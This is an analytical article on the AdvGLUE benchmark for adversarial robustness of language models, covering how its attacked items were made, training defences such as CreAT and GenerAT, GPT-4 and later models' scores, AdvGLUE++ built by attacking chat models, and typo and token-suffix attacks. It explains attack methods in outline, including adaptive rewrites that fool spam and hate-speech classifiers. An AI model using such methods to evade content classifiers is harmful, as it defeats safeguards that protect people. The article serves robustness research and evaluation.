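AdvGLUE's items are much less typical than that. Attacks generated them, and the filter kept them specifically because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so an item that was hard for those models may be easy for T5. The filter also leaves too few easy items for any reweighting to produce a reliable score. In the worked example, only about 0.2% of the texts that pass the filter are easy, which would be two of the 942 curated items in AdvGLUE's SST-2 test set.

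A benchmark that allowed this correction would keep every altered text that passed human review, whether or not it fooled a surrogate. It would also measure the difficulty of each original with models not used in the attack. The main obstacle is the amount of annotation required. On SST-2, the transfer filter removed so many successful word-level attacks that annotators might have had nearly four times as many texts to read without it.

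## Do later and larger models still fall this far?

Later and larger models fall less far on AdvGLUE's original test set. The best fine-tuned model of 2022 fell about 27 points from ordinary to adversarial text, and GPT-4 fell about 10 in 2023. Later attacks, some aimed at newer models, have caused larger drops, although people have rarely checked the altered texts as carefully as AdvGLUE's annotators did. Searches of research papers found no AdvGLUE score for any frontier model of 2026, so the evidence on the newest models comes from other tests.

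### The leaderboard after 2021

DeBERTa led the AdvGLUE leaderboard in August 2021 with a score of 60.86. A model trained with a method called CreAT reached 62.49 in March 2022, and the latest entry on the leaderboard, an unnamed one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, reached 65.45 that July.

CreAT is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Most such methods for text add a small harmful change $\delta$ to the word vectors, chosen to push the prediction away from the right label. On some tasks, according to *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, these changes mislead the small classifier on top but barely disturb the network's representation of the text. CreAT looks for a change that does both:

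$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon}\; D\big(y,\,p(x+\delta)\big) - \tau\,S\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big).$$

$D$ measures how far the prediction $p$ is from the correct label $y$, $S$ is the cosine similarity between the representations $h$ before and after the change, and $\tau$ sets the balance. The model then trains on the original and the changed version with equal weight.

The leaderboard entry is a DeBERTa-Large that had extra pretraining with CreAT. Compared with the ordinary DeBERTa, it gained 5.6 points on SST-2 and 7.1 on QQP (in accuracy), but lost 6.9 on RTE and a point or two on MNLI. Some of the gain may come from extra pretraining in general rather than from CreAT in particular. The researchers checked this only for BERT-base, whose development-set average rose from 35.4 to 36.4 with ordinary extra pretraining and to 39.1 with CreAT.

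### ChatGPT and GenerAT

AdvGLUE's developers kept the test labels private until 2024, so most researchers in 2023 used the smaller development set. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested ten models on it without further training. For the inference tasks, they used versions of DeBERTa and BART already fine-tuned on inference data. Zhao and Mao then compared those results with those of their own method, GenerAT. The table shows some of the averages.

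| Model | Method | Development-set average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Fine-tuning | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | Prompting | 56.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | Fine-tuning | 66.9 |
| ChatGPT | Prompting | 70.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | GenerAT | 80.1 |

GenerAT addresses a weakness of methods like CreAT, which shift word vectors by amounts that may not correspond to any real word. It turns the shift into actual words:

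1. Find the harmful direction. The program calculates how a small change to each word vector would raise the classifier's error.
2. Choose replacement words. It hides some of the words and adds the harmful shift to the vectors. A second network, the generator, then fills the gaps. The generator uses the same word vectors as the classifier, so the shift steers it towards words that fit the context and also mislead the classifier.
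3. Train the classifier on both versions of the text, minimising

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{detect}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{agree}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong labels on the original text. The second penalises failures to identify replaced words, and the third penalises any difference between the predictions for the two versions. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

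The second term is ELECTRA's pretraining exercise with harder material, since GenerAT's generator proposes words that are likely to cause errors.

Zhao and Mao also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Plain fine-tuning scored 66.9. Adding the harmful replacements and the agreement term raised the score to 71.1, adding only the word-spotting exercise raised it to 73.7, and the full method scored 80.1. The full method's gain of 13.2 points is slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains, 11.0 points.

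Like ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 was pretrained to detect replaced words. With plain fine-tuning, it got 79.0% on RTE and 64.2% on matched MNLI, while ELECTRA got 14.6% on the matched MNLI test set. The pretraining task alone can't explain ELECTRA's low score, and more training to detect replaced words seems to help.

GenerAT reduced accuracy on ordinary text only slightly. Its model averaged 92.6 on the same five tasks, so the average fell 12.5 points on AdvGLUE. On QQP, the model scored 89.7% on both ordinary and adversarial text.

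Zhao and Mao say that GenerAT nearly doubles the accuracy of earlier robust training methods, the best of which scored 45.7. But that method used BERT-Large, and 21 points of the 34-point difference come from starting with DeBERTa-v3 instead.

GenerAT also sets no limit on how far a replacement may change the meaning. In one example from Zhao and Mao, a question about an astronaut dying on the ISS becomes one about an astronaut dying on Mars, while "International Space Station" in the paired question becomes "International Flight Station". The two questions are no longer duplicates, but the agreement term would still train the model to treat them as it treated the originals.

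### Why these scores can't be set beside those of 2021

The development set is small. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 738 items: 148 for SST-2, 78 for QQP, 121 matched and 162 mismatched for MNLI, 148 for QNLI and 81 for RTE. A score of 80% on QQP has a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{78}} \approx 0.089,$$

or about 9 points either way. For an average over the five tasks, the margin is about 4 points. ChatGPT's lead of 3 points over plain DeBERTa-v3 could be luck, but GenerAT's lead of 10 over ChatGPT probably isn't.

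The averages also leave out the mismatched MNLI items and the F1 score for QQP, both of which lowered the 2021 figures. BERT-Large averages 41.8 here but 33.7 on the full test set, which shows how much the choice of data can matter.

Prompting is another difference. A fine-tuned model learns from the training data of the datasets that AdvGLUE's builders altered, including the accidental links between words and labels. A prompted model hasn't trained on that data unless its pretraining included it. Wang, Hu and colleagues think ChatGPT may have trained on all of GLUE.

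Prompted models can also fail for reasons unrelated to adversarial text. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and GPT-J has 6 billion, yet their scores are identical on all five tasks. The most likely explanation is that both gave the same answer to nearly every item, although a copying error is also possible.

Leaked answers are another problem for newer models, because the test labels came out in January 2024 and may be in the training data of any model trained since.

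### GPT-4 on the original test set

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has the most useful comparison because it covers the full test set and also gives scores for ordinary text. The table shows the percentage correct on ordinary text and then on AdvGLUE, using the prompt that worked best for each GPT model on AdvGLUE.

| Task | Best leaderboard entry | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
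| SST-2 | 96.0 → 59.1 | 84.2 → 62.6 | 88.0 → 75.1 |
| QQP | 89.0 → 69.7 | 85.4 → 82.0 | 92.2 → 88.9 |
| MNLI, matched | 91.8 → 64.0 | 68.1 → 57.7 | 83.3 → 70.2 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 91.7 → 57.9 | 72.9 → 53.0 | 84.5 → 69.8 |
| QNLI | 95.8 → 64.0 | 78.3 → 67.0 | 85.3 → 78.1 |
| RTE | 91.7 → 79.9 | 85.9 → 81.9 | 96.7 → 88.5 |
| Average | 92.7 → 65.8 | 79.1 → 67.4 | 88.3 → 78.4 |
| Fall in points | 26.9 | 11.8 | 9.9 |

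The averages here count six accuracies equally, which is why the best entry has 65.8 instead of 65.45.

GPT-3.5's fall is 15 points smaller than the leaderboard entry's, but mostly because it scores 13.5 points lower on ordinary text. It scores only 1.6 points higher on adversarial text. GPT-4 also scores lower than the leaderboard entry on ordinary text, by about 4 points, but it scores 12.6 points higher on adversarial text.

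For the GPT models, "ordinary text" means the unaltered originals of AdvGLUE's items. *DecodingTrust* also tested both models on the whole SST-2 development set, so for this task one can separate the effect of choosing difficult sentences from the effect of altering them. With the simplest prompt, the results are:

| Model | All SST-2 sentences | Originals of AdvGLUE's items | AdvGLUE's items |
|---|---|---|---|
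| GPT-4 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.7% | 84.2% | 62.6% |

GPT-4 loses 7 points on the unaltered text and another 17.5 once the text is altered. GPT-3.5 loses 4 points and then 22. The split between the two losses is approximate, because the two experiments may have used different prompts and about a tenth of AdvGLUE's SST-2 items have no original. The second loss also includes a selection effect, because AdvGLUE kept only alterations that had fooled other models.

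Scores on some tasks depend heavily on the prompt. A longer description of the QQP task lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on ordinary question pairs from 85.4% to 61.1%, a much larger drop than the adversarial changes caused. Warning the models about typos and odd synonyms didn't help much. With that warning, GPT-3.5 gave an answer outside the permitted list on 9.8% of the adversarial items, compared with 2.6% of the ordinary ones. It often replied that a sentence was jumbled, which is true of some of AdvGLUE's text but counts as an error.

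By then, typos had lost most of their effect. GPT-4 misclassified 9% of the items with typos made by TextBugger, compared with 25% of those made with TextFooler and 33% to 37% of those with distracting additions. These rates include errors it would also have made on the original text.

### AdvGLUE++: attacks on chat models

*DecodingTrust* also describes a new test set, AdvGLUE++, made by attacking three open chat models as surrogates: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. The researchers adapted AdvGLUE's five word-level attacks to models that answer in words. Each attack was designed to lower the probability that the model would write the correct label after the prompt. The researchers then gave the successful texts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows the percentage each got right, by surrogate.

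| Task | Alpaca: GPT-4 | Alpaca: GPT-3.5 | Vicuna: GPT-4 | Vicuna: GPT-3.5 | StableVicuna: GPT-4 | StableVicuna: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.2 | 64.9 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 78.6 | 70.6 |
| QQP | 23.1 | 24.6 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| MNLI, matched | 65.7 | 53.4 | 47.4 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 61.7 | 52.0 | 31.5 | 19.7 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| QNLI | 57.5 | 54.2 | 76.4 | 71.1 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
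| RTE | 48.6 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 51.8 | 56.3 |
| Average | 55.6 | 49.2 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| Fall from ordinary text | 32.0 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 24.3 | 19.4 |

The falls of 19 to 32 points are two to three times as large as those on AdvGLUE. *DecodingTrust* concludes that both models remain vulnerable to strong attacks. GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 on average, but its score falls at least as much.

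The pattern across tasks makes this conclusion less certain. On SST-2, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both do better on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE. The largest losses are on tasks that compare two texts, where changing one word can easily change the right answer and make the original label wrong. Wrong labels would explain why GPT-4 gets 23% on the QQP items made to fool Alpaca, far below chance, and why GPT-3.5 gets nearly the same score. The main account of AdvGLUE++ mentions no human check of the labels.

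### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest AdvGLUE scores found come from *aiXamine* (2025), a platform that runs many safety tests on language models. It uses 576 development items, leaving out mismatched MNLI, together with AdvGLUE++. These are averages over the five tasks:

| Model | AdvGLUE, development set | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.8 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6 | 55.8 |
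| Grok 3 | 74.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 10.1 | 5.7 |

*aiXamine* gives no scores for ordinary GLUE text, so we can't calculate a fall from these figures. They do show little progress on the old items, since GPT-4o scores about the same as ChatGPT did two years earlier.

The last row almost certainly reflects a scoring failure. That model got 0% on both RTE and SST-2, where guessing would give about 50%. The scoring program probably couldn't find a valid answer in the model's output. *aiXamine* instead attributes the result to a loss of robustness from training on another model's reasoning. The other scores may also include some of these failures.

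The first four models come from four different companies, yet all score between 43% and 50%, near chance, on AdvGLUE++'s QQP and RTE items. They score between 76% and 80% on its SST-2 items. Wrong labels are a more natural explanation for such similar near-chance scores than four strong models all being equally weak on QQP and RTE.

*aiXamine* also includes a test of SST-2 sentences with random misspellings and extra spaces. These errors hardly affect the same four models, which got 92% to 95% of the sentences right, but only 64% to 80% of AdvGLUE's SST-2 items. AdvGLUE's items are still hard for models that weren't used to create them, possibly because the reviews are lukewarm, the labels are doubtful, or many models share the same weaknesses.

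Newly written attacks can still fool later models. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. PromptAttack, whose small edits had fooled GPT-3.5 on 48% of inputs in 2023, fooled these models about 1% of the time or less. Attacks that rewrote each text and adjusted to the model's answers succeeded on between a quarter and all of the inputs, depending on the task. All these rates exclude inputs the model got wrong before the attack.

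Those success rates are probably too high. A language model judged whether the rewritten text kept its meaning, and Sultana and colleagues noticed that Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to versions that kept only fragments of the original. If a spam message is cut down to a harmless fragment, a classifier that labels it "not spam" is correct, and the attack hasn't fooled it.

Random typos are a weaker test than an attack, but they are the only test here with results for a 2026 frontier model. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one typo in 10% of the words in each prompt, either a neighbouring key or two swapped letters. The four tasks were reading comprehension, physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and school mathematics. The table shows average accuracy.

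| Model | Ordinary text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4's score falls by about as much as GPT-4o's. Adding filler such as "um" did almost no harm to the open models' scores, which fits Zhu and colleagues' view that the damage comes from misspelt words breaking into unfamiliar pieces. Some of the loss may not reflect model errors, because damaged numbers account for many of the failures in mathematics, and a typo in a number can change the correct answer.

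The evidence above is no substitute for testing current models on carefully checked adversarial text. Even in 2026, Liu and colleagues tested their transfer attack on older models, including Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5.

### Do size and thinking time help?

Larger models resist attacks better on some tasks and worse on others. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* describes an attack that adds ten chosen tokens to the end of a text. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier, which has 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion. Without the attack, their accuracies were at least 86.1% and 95.5%, respectively. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

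Size helped more when the researchers also trained the models on attacked text, because larger models needed fewer examples to improve. But the attacker still had the advantage. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation.

Typo studies disagree in a similar way. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), misspelling 20% of the characters changed 16.0% of a decision model's answers at 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% at 4 billion and 6.0% at 9 billion, though a changed answer isn't always a wrong one. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests how well models recognise what a user wants. Typos lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B by 1.3 points, Llama-3.1-8B by 6.9 and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 25.9. These models are about the same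 size, so size can't explain the range, although each figure comes from a single run on 500 items.

Letting models reason for longer before they answer has made them more robust to several kinds of attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, the attack's success rate fell towards zero in many cases, with important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made them less robust when attackers could access the intermediate steps.

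Reasoning, however, made GPT-5.4's losses from typos larger. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that extra computation should help more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Fragments of misspelt words are rare in training data, so longer reasoning might do little for them. This would explain why reasoning didn't help, but not why it increased the losses.

### Better models, old targets or leaked answers?

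Leaked test labels can't explain GPT-4's result, because *DecodingTrust* appeared in June 2023, before the labels came out. GPT-4 may have seen the original GLUE sentences, but if it had memorised their labels, it should have scored close to 100% on them, and it scored 88.3%. GPT-4o's score of 71.1 on the development set, which had been public for longer, shows no sign of memorised answers either. For models trained since 2024, a leak remains possible, and no study found so far tests for one.

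Some of the improvement is real. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same test, which was built without attacking either model. But GPT-4 also scored 9 points higher on the originals, so most of its lead comes from being a better classifier in general. GenerAT is stronger evidence that training can make a model more resistant, because it gained 13 points with the same pretrained model and the same items. However, Zhao and Mao did not attack their model directly, and other defences have raised AdvGLUE scores without helping much under direct attack.

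The age of the target models probably matters too. AdvGLUE++ seems to show this, but its doubtful labels make it weak evidence. Sultana and colleagues' results are better evidence. The older small edits almost never fooled GPT-4o, but rewrites that adjusted to its answers often did. Lan and colleagues made edits against the decision model Jev, and these also fooled Jev more often than they fooled five other models of the same period, even after a label check.

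A single experiment could distinguish the three explanations. Researchers would collect sentences written after a model's training ended and alter them in two ways, using AdvGLUE's original method against BERT and RoBERTa, and by attacking the new model directly. Annotators would check every label. If the model did much worse on the new sentences aimed at BERT and RoBERTa than on AdvGLUE itself, it had probably seen AdvGLUE's answers. If it did well on those sentences but badly under direct attack, its smaller gap came from AdvGLUE's examples being aimed at other models. The smaller gap would reflect greater robustness only if the model did well on both sets.
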